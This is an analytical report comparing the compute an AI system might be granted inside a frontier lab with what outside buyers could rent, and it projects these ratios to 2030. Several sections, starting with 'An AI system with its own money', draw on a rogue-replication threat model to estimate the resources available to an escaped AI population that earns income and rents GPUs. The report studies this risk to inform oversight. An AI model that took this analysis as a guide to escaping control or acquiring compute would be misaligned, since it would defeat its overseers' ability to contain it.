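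Renting all of OpenAI's research compute for a year would cost an outsider more than the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute for all purposes in 2025. This is because OpenAI's fleet was much smaller for most of that year than at the end, and the company probably paid less per hour than an outsider would.

### What different outsiders can spend

A person with $10,000 a year can rent one eight-GPU server for about 22 days, the equivalent of running half an H100 all year. A small firm with $100,000 can keep about five H100s running all year. These figures assume the one-year contract price, which neither buyer is likely to get. At October's median advertised price of $3.53, both would get a third less compute.

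Many organizations now have AI budgets of this size. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that almost 12,000 organizations now pay Anthropic $100,000 or more a year, up from under 1,000 the year before, and that about 250 of them pay at least $10 million. These customers buy Claude's output rather than renting chips themselves. Anthropic spends about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving paying customers, so $10 million of Claude use runs on roughly 86 H100e at $2 an hour. The same $10 million could rent 486 H100s.

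A funded start-up could plausibly spend $10 million a year on compute. About 250 organizations spend that much with Anthropic, and each could presumably afford to rent GPUs instead. They couldn't all do so at once, because together they would need about 121,000 H100s, roughly a hundred times what seemed to be available on the short-term market in early 2026.

A few start-ups have far more money or far better connections. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, bases its estimates for several young AI labs on a deal between Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati. The two companies announced in March 2026 that Thinking Machines would deploy at least 1 GW of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, with a target of early 2027. At the GB200's rate of 1,210 H100e per megawatt, 1 GW is about 1.2 million H100e. That much compute would cost around $16 billion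 a year at recent long-contract prices, so the start-up will need enormous revenue or investors willing to wait a long time for a return.

University groups depend more on winning supercomputer allocations than on money. The ratios below use the median 2026 award on the Aurora supercomputer (about 460 H100-years) and the largest, AuroraGPT's (1,740). Most university groups get far less.

South Korea's first government purchase, about 26,000 H100e, is a reasonable example of a national programme because a public body decides who uses the chips. For a large cloud company, the relevant amount is the compute left after the frontier labs take their share. Google had at least 1.2 million H100e left at the end of 2025, and Meta, which runs its own data centres on the same scale, had at least 0.7 million.

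### An AI system with its own money

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) is an early attempt to work out how large an uncontrolled population of AI systems could become. METR found no decisive barrier to such systems multiplying to the equivalent of thousands or millions of human workers. In one of its illustrations, the systems earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

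In late 2024, one-year H100 contracts cost about $2 per GPU-hour, according to SemiAnalysis, so $100 million would have rented about 5,700 H100s for a year. At $2.35, it rents about 4,860. An income of $500 million, at the upper end of METR's illustration, would rent about 24,300 at that price.

This budget is for a whole population of AI systems, so a single system might not control it. Separate copies might disagree or compete for the same GPUs. The figure also illustrates what might be possible with the systems of 2024 in mind, and more capable systems could perhaps earn more.

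Competition is a reason to expect less. An escaped system with no unusual skill would have to compete for income with businesses that also use AI models and have customers, legal contracts and cheaper compute. As AI models got better at a kind of work, more firms would offer it, which would push down what anyone could earn from it. An escaped system that was clearly ahead of every publicly available model would face much less competition, at least until other developers caught up.

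These considerations don't narrow the budget much. The ratios below therefore use three incomes, $1 million, $100 million and $500 million a year.

### The ratios

A funded start-up with $10 million a year illustrates the calculation:

outside H100e = $10,000,000 ÷ (8,760 × $2.35) ≈ 486

An AI system with the 1 percent grant would have about 18 times as much compute as the start-up (8,700 ÷ 486). With a 10 percent grant it would have about 180 times as much, and with all of OpenAI's research compute about 1,800 times as much.

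The table gives the same ratio for other buyers. The ratios for renters hold only if renters can find all the GPUs they can afford, and often they can't.

| Outside buyer | Outside H100e | 0.1% grant | 1% grant | 10% grant | 100% grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with $10,000 a year | 0.5 | 1,800 | 18,000 | 180,000 | 1.8 million |
| Small firm with $100,000 | 4.9 | 180 | 1,800 | 18,000 | 180,000 |
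| AI system with $1 million | 49 | 18 | 180 | 1,800 | 18,000 |
| University group, median Aurora award | 460 | 1.9 | 19 | 190 | 1,900 |
| Start-up with $10 million | 486 | 1.8 | 18 | 180 | 1,800 |
| University group, largest award | 1,740 | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| AI system with $100 million | 4,860 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 18 | 180 |
| AI system with $500 million | 24,300 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 36 |
| South Korea's first government purchase | 26,000 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 33 |
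| Meta's remaining compute | 700,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Google's remaining compute | 1,200,000 | 0.0007 | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.7 |

Most of the outside figures are from 2026, but all of these ratios use OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. If the fleet has since tripled and research still takes half of it, a grant of the same percentage of research compute is now three times as large.

### When money stops helping

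The availability limit changes the ratios most for buyers with large budgets. In early 2026 the whole short-term market may have had about 1,100 H100s available, which would have cost about $23 million a year at $2.35 an hour each. An AI system that needed GPUs immediately could therefore have rented about the same number with $100 million as with $500 million, and the ratio for a 1 percent grant would have been about 8 in both cases.

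The estimate of 1,100 is very rough and leaves out whole data centres such as Colossus 1. But a newcomer looking for one linked cluster might have found 64 GPUs at most. The 1 percent grant is about 136 times that, whether the buyer has $10 million or $500 million.

Even a buyer who offers more than the usual price may not find servers. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000*, a Chinese market report from September 2026, describes a customer who wanted H100 servers for three months and offered 100,000 yuan a month for each, 18 percent above the top of the usual range. The deal fell through because no servers were available. At about 7 yuan to the dollar, the offer was worth around $2.45 per GPU-hour for an eight-GPU server, a little above the American contract price from March.

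The same market had plenty of other chips. A cluster of 158 servers with Huawei's Ascend 910C chips was for rent in five batches at 66,000 yuan a month each. If every server had eight chips, the cluster came to about 1,000 H100e. How much compute an outside buyer can rent can therefore depend heavily on which chips their software can use. A team that could use Huawei's chips might have rented more compute than the 0.1 percent grant provides, while one limited to Nvidia GPUs would have got nothing.

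### Where the ratio falls below one

An outsider renting at $2.35 would have to spend $18 million a year to get more compute than the AI system has under the 0.1 percent grant, or $179 million a year under the 1 percent grant, provided the chips are available.

Some outsiders obtained more compute than the smaller grants would provide, without renting any. AuroraGPT's allocation was twice the size of the 0.1 percent grant, and South Korea's government bought three times as much as the 1 percent grant. The 10 percent grant is larger than any public supercomputer in service, and much larger than all of Aurora, which has 53,600 H100e.

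Only the largest technology companies can match all of OpenAI's research compute. Google's remaining 1.2 million H100e gives a ratio of 0.7, but this figure is uncertain. If DeepMind's use was at the top of Epoch AI's range and Google's total was no larger, the remainder would fall to about 0.2 million H100e and the ratio would rise to nearly 4. The ratio for Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta combined stays below one even on the most cautious estimate of their remaining compute, 1.6 million H100e.

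However, nearly all of those chips are already committed to other work. If Google could free only a tenth of its remainder for a new research project, the project would have 120,000 H100e. That would still be more than the 10 percent grant, but OpenAI's full research compute would be about seven times larger.

Thinking Machines Lab's planned gigawatt is about 1.2 million H100e. If OpenAI's research compute triples during 2026, it will reach about 2.6 million H100e before the start-up's systems arrive, and the ratio will be about 2. Using OpenAI's compute before that growth, 870,000 H100e, gives a ratio of about 0.7, which seems to put the start-up above the largest grant as well, but that compares amounts from different dates.

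### How the uncertainties combine

The ratio comes from multiplying and dividing several inputs, so raising two of them by 20 percent each can raise the result by 44 percent. The table changes the inputs one at a time to show which ones matter, starting from the $10 million start-up and the 1 percent grant, where the ratio is 18.

| Input | Range | Resulting ratio |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total compute | 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e | 13 to 22 |
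| Research share | 46% to 66% | 17 to 24 |
| Price per H100-hour | $2.10 to $4.50 | 16 to 34 |
| GPUs the buyer can find | 64 to 486 | 18 to 136 |
| Share granted | 0.1% to 100% | 1.8 to 1,800 |

The range for OpenAI's total is Epoch AI's 90 percent interval. The research share ranges from a low figure that allows for error in OpenAI's reported 2025 spending to 66 percent, the minimum that Tom's Hardware calculated for Anthropic in the first half of 2026. Prices range from the cheapest one-year contracts in SemiAnalysis's April range to Nebius's on-demand price from October, which is $4.50, up from $3.85, according to Asianet Newsable.

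The ratio is about 11 if the first three inputs are all at the end of their range that favours the start-up, and about 57 if they are all at the end that favours the lab. The high figure is 5.4 times the low one, even though none of the three inputs varies by much more than a factor of two.

Such extreme combinations are unlikely if the errors are independent. A more realistic range comes from taking the natural logarithm of top ÷ bottom for each input, squaring these logarithms, adding them up and taking the square root:

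√(0.56² + 0.36² + 0.76²) ≈ 1.01, and e^1.01 ≈ 2.75

The combined range then runs from roughly 15 to 40, a factor of about 2.75. This is only a guide, because the ranges for price and research share aren't formal 90 percent intervals. The middle is above 18 because most of the plausible prices are higher than $2.35.

Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's total from the company's spending, which gave an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million H100e. Using this interval would widen the range of ratios only to about 10 to 63, so OpenAI's total is one of the less important uncertainties.

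GPUs become expensive and hard to find at the same time, and both changes raise the ratio. If a start-up could find only 64 GPUs, the price would no longer matter, and its ratio would be 90 to 225 across the ranges for OpenAI's total and research share.

The price has also changed enough within a year to alter the result. At Silicon Data's prices in *Какая амортизация GPU?*, a start-up with $10 million a year could have rented about 570 H100s in January 2026 but only about 380 in August. The ratio for a 1 percent grant would have risen from 15 to 23 with no change inside the lab.

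Outsiders who needed more memory did worse. From January to October, rental prices rose 160 percent for the H200 and 120 percent for the B200, according to Ornn data reported by Asianet Newsable. In October, the same money rented only 38 percent as many H200s and 45 percent as many B200s as in January. A lab that already had a multi-year fixed-price contract would have avoided these increases.

For a given buyer, the share granted matters far more than any other input. It could vary a thousandfold, and outsiders have very little direct evidence about it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that labs report how their compute divides between stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and customers. The paper rates this as moderately to highly feasible, because labs probably track their compute closely to control costs and plan infrastructure. Public estimates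 based on spending can't provide this breakdown.

Even those figures wouldn't by themselves reveal the share granted to agents, since a person might have ordered any of the jobs, but they would help set an upper limit on it. If internal inference took 5 percent of a lab's research compute, for example, running all its agents couldn't take more than that. The remaining question would be how many experiments the agents could start.

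### Whether equal numbers of chips are equally useful

A thousand H100e in a lab may accomplish more than a thousand H100e outside it. This is a serious objection to the ratios, because H100e measures only a chip's rated arithmetic speed.

Labs often get more out of their hardware than outside buyers do. In their largest contracts, they help choose a cluster's storage, network and processors, and usually rent "bare metal", meaning servers without the provider's management software. SemiAnalysis explains that labs have the engineers to customize these systems and get more performance for the money. A start-up that rents whatever is available can't customize its cluster this way. If its utilization is half the lab's, the ratio of useful compute for the 1 percent grant is 36 instead of 18.

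Different jobs also suit different chips. SemiAnalysis finds that large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, run best on big linked systems such as the GB300 NVL72. Training can still be cheapest on H100s. An outsider might therefore lose very little by using older chips to train a small model, but could lose a lot by using them to run a frontier model.

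A second customer in the Shanghai report wanted 16 H100 servers but would accept 10 H200 servers instead, apparently treating each H200 as worth about 1.6 H100s. This gives a rough idea of how much chip type can matter, because H100e counts the two chips as equal. Customers in that market do compare chips by computing power, so the higher value placed on the H200 probably reflects its extra memory.

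An AI system also needs compute to run itself. Suppose an escaped system has rented 486 H100s and needs 200 of them to keep its own copies working, which leaves 286 for experiments. An identical system inside the lab with a 1 percent grant would have 8,500 left, so the ratio for experiments would be about 30. This effect grows as the outside supply shrinks, and a system that can rent only 64 GPUs might have none left for experiments.

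Some differences favor outsiders. A lab can withdraw a grant of compute at any time, while a renter with a one-year contract can usually keep its chips until the contract ends. Monitoring may use some of the lab's compute, and agents at the lab might have to wait for approval before large runs. Outsiders who pay for every hour have a strong reason to use their chips efficiently. An escaped system could take the lab's training methods and waste less compute than another outsider would.

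A twofold difference in utilization and a 1.6-fold difference in the value of each chip could together change the useful ratio by about a factor of three. When the chip ratio is between about one-third and three, it is therefore unclear which side has more useful compute. AuroraGPT's advantage over the 0.1 percent grant is within that range, as is Google's over all of OpenAI's research compute. The ratio of 1,800 between the full grant and a $10 million start-up is far outside it.

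No such factor is enough for a large training run, which an outsider with 5,000 scattered H100s might be unable to do at all.

### Published estimates of the gap

The labs look much smaller in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, which estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. Everyone else together therefore had about six to nine times as much. If we count only the half of its compute that OpenAI used for research, everyone else had at least 11 times as much.

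This is consistent with the ratios here, since both start from the same estimate of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI compares one lab with the rest of the world, including rival labs and the chips that run social media feeds. No outside buyer could rent all of that. A start-up with $10 million a year could rent about 0.003 percent of the world's 16 million running H100e year-round, while OpenAI's research compute is about 5 percent of that total.

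A closer comparison is between the decentralized Templar network and a single frontier data centre. The data centre is about 300 times faster by Epoch AI's estimate, and more than 4,000 times faster based on the details of Templar's own training run. The 10 percent grant is about 280 times the network's average of 310 H100e, and all of OpenAI's research compute is about 2,800 times that average. A data centre and a grant aren't the same thing, but a gap of hundreds or thousands of times seems about right for outsiders of Templar's size.

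## Projecting the ratio to 2030

A ratio worked out for 2026 could be badly out of date by 2030, because both the labs' compute and the outsiders' are changing quickly. The ratio changes by this rule:

new ratio = old ratio × lab growth × change in research share × change in share granted ÷ growth in outside compute

Each term is a multiple, so 3 means a tripling and 0.8 means a fall of a fifth. An AI system with a 1 percent grant had 18 times as much compute as a start-up with $10 million a year, based on OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 and the March 2026 rental price. Suppose OpenAI's fleet triples during 2026 and the other lab terms stay the same. The rise in the H100 price from $2.35 to $2.95 an hour reduces the number of H100s the start-up can afford from 486 to 387, a multiple of 0.8. The ratio at the end of 2026 is then 18 × 3 ÷ 0.8, or about 67.

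Changes in the research share have had a smaller effect. OpenAI's share fell from about 74 to 55 percent in 2025, which on its own would have cut the ratio by a quarter. According to Tom's Hardware's figures, Anthropic's minimum share rose from 51 percent in the first half of 2025 to 66 percent in the first half of 2026, which would have raised the ratio by about 30 percent.

How fast an outsider's compute grows depends on its budget. AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. If rental prices fell to match, a fixed budget would rent 1.3 times as much compute every year, but in 2026 they did not. A buyer whose budget grows with the market can increase its compute much faster.

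### How much of the world's compute the labs can take

OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI illustrates what could happen next with two labs that start at 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

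That gives 41 percent after two and a half years and 84 percent after five. The table shows the same example, with the world's compute at the start set to 1.

| Years | World | Two labs | Everyone else | Labs' share | Everyone else's growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% | |
| 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 27% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 9 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 36% | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 27 | 12.8 | 14.2 | 47% | 2.4 times |
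| 4 | 81 | 51.2 | 29.8 | 63% | 2.1 times |
| 5 | 243 | 204.8 | 38.2 | 84% | 1.3 times |

Outsiders would hardly notice for the first three years, because the compute left for them would still more than double each year. In the fifth year it would grow by only 28 percent. In the sixth, the labs would need 819 units of compute, but the world would have only 729.

So the labs' growth has to slow to the world's rate by then, or the world's has to speed up. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth at that point would require capital spending on AI to more than double every year, even with better chips. It expects such spending to be about $1 trillion in 2027. Even just doubling it each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7 percent of the 2025 world economy, which Mint, citing the World Bank, puts at $118 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were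 already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

The limit is more certain than the date the labs would reach it. Starting from 15 percent, the two labs would reach 63 percent after five years. But if the five largest labs together started at 45 percent and all grew at this pace, they would reach 100 percent in less than three years.

The world's compute may not keep tripling either. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. With chips becoming 30 percent more cost-effective each year, that spending buys about 2.2 times as many H100e as the year before. The world's stock tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, so manufacturers sold about 13 million that year. Selling 2.2 times as many in 2026 would bring the stock to about 49 million, or 2.5 times its 2025 level, and annual growth would fall towards 2.2 times in later years.

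### What OpenAI and Anthropic plan to spend

OpenAI forecasts that its data-centre capacity will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI uses 12 GW at the end of that year as an example, which would mean capacity growing 2.5 times a year from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. At the GB200's 1,210 H100e per megawatt, 12 GW would provide 14.5 million H100e, and newer chips would provide more.

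Even a fleet that large might not give OpenAI a much larger share of the world's compute. If the world's 16 million running H100e tripled twice by the end of 2027, OpenAI would have about 10 percent, roughly the same share as in 2025. If the world's compute grew 2.4-fold a year instead, OpenAI would have 16 percent.

In a July presentation, OpenAI projected that it would spend $856 billion on compute to 2030, according to Stan. If that total covers 2026 to 2030 and starts from the $50 billion planned for 2026, spending has to grow by about 64 percent a year, reaching $366 billion in 2030. With compute getting 30 percent cheaper each year, OpenAI's compute would grow about 2.1 times a year, half the rate of 2024 and 2025.

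Contracts already cover much of this. The investment firm Bernstein estimates that OpenAI's disclosed agreements, mainly with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, will lead to $614 billion of spending by 2030 (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). Bernstein assumes that every project goes to plan. If data centres are late, some of the spending would fall after 2030, because OpenAI owes most of the money only as capacity arrives.

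The 10 November 2026 version of Anthropic's prospectus lists $900.9 billion of commitments, which Observer reports are nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, which is 1.8 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter spending. About half of the total is due by the end of 2030, Mint reports, and much of the rest runs to 2045.

If half is $450 billion, subtracting the first year leaves $380 billion for the following 39 months, or $117 billion a year. Anthropic's spending would then grow about 1.5 times a year and its compute about 1.9 times. Its compute bill in the third quarter was nearly five times as large as a year earlier. The 1.9 is a minimum, because Anthropic will surely sign more contracts before 2030 and could also buy more short-term capacity.

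### Which commitments are binding

The large totals in the news combine money that a lab has to pay with money that it might pay.

| Amount | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, $70.7 billion | Year to September 2027 | Purchase commitments and leases |
| Anthropic, $900.9 billion | Through 2045 | Purchase commitments and leases |
| Anthropic, $150–175 billion | Not fixed | Anthropic's estimate, with no fixed dollar commitment |
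| Anthropic to SpaceX, up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Ceiling, and either side can leave in 2027 |
| OpenAI, $614 billion | To 2030 | Bernstein's estimate from disclosed contracts |
| OpenAI, $856 billion | To 2030 | OpenAI's projection |
| OpenAI, "low double-digit" gigawatts | 2027 | OpenAI's forecast |

The $150 to $175 billion is on top of Anthropic's commitments, according to National Law Review's comparison of the filings. It probably covers capacity reserved for later years. An earlier filing listed $125 to $150 billion of capacity due between 2028 and 2031, separately from signed agreements (UA.News, *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*).

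Contracts described as "commitments" are not all equally binding. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* gives enough detail to split an earlier total. Obligations to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom came to $413.7 billion, which almost exactly matches the 80 percent of the total that was binding. Nearly all of the remainder was the SpaceX deal, then worth up to $84.5 billion, and over $20 billion of capacity from AMD.

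These contracts make it hard for Anthropic to shrink its compute if customer demand falls. It would still owe most of the money, so it might as well use the chips for research or sublet them. A fall in demand could therefore raise the research share, and with it the ratio, at least until Anthropic ran short of cash.

### What could expand or limit the outside market

Neoclouds have enough planned capacity to grow quickly. CoreWeave would grow 2.7-fold just by filling the power it has already secured. SpaceX could add even more. Its AI division invested $16.44 billion in the third quarter, according to Tesla Mag. Nscale's West Virginia campus will cost roughly $53 billion per gigawatt. At that price, SpaceX's investment would pay for about 0.3 GW, or some 380,000 H100e. SpaceX will keep some of this for its own models. The investment research firm New Street Research expects SpaceX's spending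 on AI processors to nearly double in 2027, according to the Vietnamese news article *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (CafeF, 2026).

Government-backed projects would also grow fast, but from a small base. The public and national programmes counted earlier had about 217,000 H100e running or purchased, compared with about 6 million announced. Building all 6 million by the end of 2030 would require capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year. Building half would require 1.9-fold growth a year, about the rate the labs' plans imply.

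Memory and power limit everyone, though not equally. The labs' suppliers can order memory far ahead if it stays scarce through 2027. OpenAI would need about 10 GW more power within two years to reach 12 GW. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need and to bring new generation online. In June 2026, US energy regulators ordered six regional grid operators to explain or reform their rules for connecting large electricity users, according to IBTimes UK. A company that can pay for its own generators will probably get connected sooner than a small neocloud.

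Finance is the tightest limit for the smaller suppliers. Waters (2026) reports in *The Pump Before the Dump* that CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded about 18 percent in late November. At that rate, interest on the $53 million cost of a megawatt of data centre would be about $9.5 million a year, or about 60 percent of the $16 million a megawatt earns each year under recent long contracts. Even so, banks are arranging $4.5 billion for CoreWeave against a contract with Meta. Waters also reports that Nvidia cut its commitments to neoclouds from $36 billion to $32 billion and made them conditional on the neoclouds finding finance.

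The November rule on renting US chips to Chinese companies has stopped projects in Southeast Asia. Freedom Bunker's *Causing Sheer Chaos* (2026), a repost of market commentary, reports that lenders have paused a $480 million loan for a Singapore cloud company and are reviewing a $6.6 billion loan for data centres in Malaysia. It also quotes a Goldman Sachs trading desk that now expects an "air pocket" in data-centre orders sometime in 2027.

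### Three scenarios

The scenarios start from the ratio of 67 at the end of 2026. They keep the grant at 1 percent and hold the research share constant. They also assume that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 25 percent of the world's running compute then, which is near the top of the range that Epoch AI's figures imply, and that both labs' compute grows at the same rate. Growth rates are annual.

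| Scenario | Two labs' compute | Everyone else's compute | Compute per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs absorb the market | 2.5 times | 1.4 times on average | Unchanged |
| Both grow alike | 1.9 times | 1.9 times | 1.3 times |
| Demand falls | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | Doubles in 2027, then 1.3 times |

The world's compute grows by a factor of 1.9 each year in both of the first two scenarios, so they differ only in who gets it. That growth would require capital spending of roughly $3.5 trillion in 2030, far less than fourfold growth would require. When labs absorb the market, scarcity raises rents enough to cancel the gains from better chips.

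In the third scenario, capital spending is only a little higher in 2030 than in 2026. Rents drop by 35 percent in 2027 while chips improve by 30 percent, so each dollar rents twice as much compute (1.3 ÷ 0.65). The labs' compute grows more slowly than their contracts imply, because some suppliers deliver late and the labs sublet or renegotiate part of the rest.

The results are for two buyers that each start with 387 H100e. One is the start-up, which has a fixed budget of $10 million a year. The other keeps a constant share of the compute that the two labs don't use, as a growing cloud company or a well-funded national programme might.

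| Scenario | Labs' share in 2030 | Fixed budget, 2028 | Fixed budget, 2030 | Growing buyer, 2028 | Growing buyer, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs absorb the market | 75% | 420 | 2,600 | 150 | 600 |
| Both grow alike | 25% | 140 | 310 | 67 | 67 |
| Demand falls | 16% | 51 | 59 | 52 | 40 |

A start-up with a fixed budget falls behind even when both sides of the market grow at the same rate, because chip prices fall more slowly than fleets grow. To keep its ratio at 67 in that scenario, it would have to increase its budget by 46 percent a year, to about $46 million in 2030. If demand falls, the ratio drops at first but rises part of the way back by 2030.

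A buyer with $100 million a year has a tenth of the start-up's ratio in each case, if it can find the chips. For an AI system outside the lab with that income, the ratio in 2030 would be about 6 if demand falls and about 260 if the labs buy up the compute on the market.

Keeping the grant at 1 percent is the weakest assumption in the table. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. If it gave that researcher 10 percent of its research compute, the start-up's ratio that year would be about 510 even with falling demand. That is higher than the 420 that would result from a 1 percent grant if the labs absorbed the market.

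### What the evidence of late 2026 favours

Rental prices showed the first sign of falling demand in November. 凤凰网's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese news article, cites a report in The Information that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's best chips fell 30 to 40 percent within weeks. The figure seems to come from a single executive at a company that runs AI models for customers. Eugene Cheah, chief executive of the start-up Featherless AI, said he had just agreed to leases of three to five years at up to 20 percent below October's average.

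Price indices fell by less. On-demand rents for the B200 dropped 8.8 percent between 8 and 24 November, according to Ornn, and SemiAnalysis recorded a similar fall followed by a slight rebound. The B300 fell from $7.72 an hour in late October to $7.19, according to Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*. The lower price is still about $3.10 per H100e-hour, no cheaper than renting an actual H100.

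SpaceX made the largest public cut, lowering its price for small, short-term clusters of Blackwell GPUs from about $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12. Even the new price is $4.30 to $5.20 per H100e-hour, and New Street Research thinks SpaceX was only bringing small customers closer to what Anthropic and Google already pay. Elon Musk confirmed the cut but said prices for large training clusters were still rising. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, small buyers are getting cheaper compute while large clusters are no easier to rent.

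There are also more sellers. At an event for trading GPU contracts, 59 percent of participants wanted to sell and 23 percent wanted to buy, according to the Taiwanese report *AI算力市場變天？* from NOWnews. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, brokers described start-ups that had reserved too much compute. According to a SemiAnalysis note described by CafeF, Anthropic may give up about 50,000 H200s at SpaceX after mid-2027, and SpaceX is already offering them at around $5 an hour each. Neither company has confirmed this. The block would be nearly twice the size of the 1 percent grant at the end of 2026, but renting all of it would cost about $2.2 billion a year.

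Part of this surplus comes from the export rule rather than from weaker demand for AI. Data centres in Southeast Asia had bought thousands of B300s to rent to Chinese companies and now need other customers. This is a one-off release of chips, which the labs could take. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, argues that the rule may make more capacity available in the US for Anthropic and OpenAI. If they buy it, the market will move towards the first scenario, even though the surplus looks like the start of the third.

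Investors' doubts have so far hurt the labs' suppliers more than the labs. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI is on course to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI has also cut its planned funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. But it had over $100 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of September and expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027, according to cash.ch's *Presse* (2026). Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and credit lines before its listing, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, and the listing raised about $81 billion more. The total would cover over three years of payments at the $70.7 billion annual rate.

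Bernstein expects specialized suppliers to suffer most if the shortage eases, because they rely on expensive loans and need to keep their chips rented continuously. If they failed, whoever bought their chips from the lenders could rent them out cheaply. That would help outsiders for a few years, but fewer companies would then build new capacity for rent.

Growth at similar rates looks the best supported of the three to 2030. OpenAI's projection and Anthropic's existing contracts both imply that their compute will roughly double each year, which is close to what the rest of the industry could manage if capital spending keeps rising. To absorb the market, the labs would have to contract for much more compute than they have so far. They may well do that, since Anthropic's disclosed total rose from $518 billion to $900.9 billion between September and November, although the two figures don't cover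 exactly the same items. For 2027 alone, lower rents seem more likely than another year like 2026.

A deliberate slowdown by the labs might not release any compute. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities, yet the company's commitments kept growing. When OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra in August, most of the affected GPUs went to other models. A pause like that leaves the lab's total compute and its research share almost unchanged, so outsiders find no more chips to rent. It can still lower the ratio by reducing the share granted to an AI system. If that grant fell by 59 percent, as the allocation to Astra-class models did, the system's ratio to the start-up would drop from 67 to 27.
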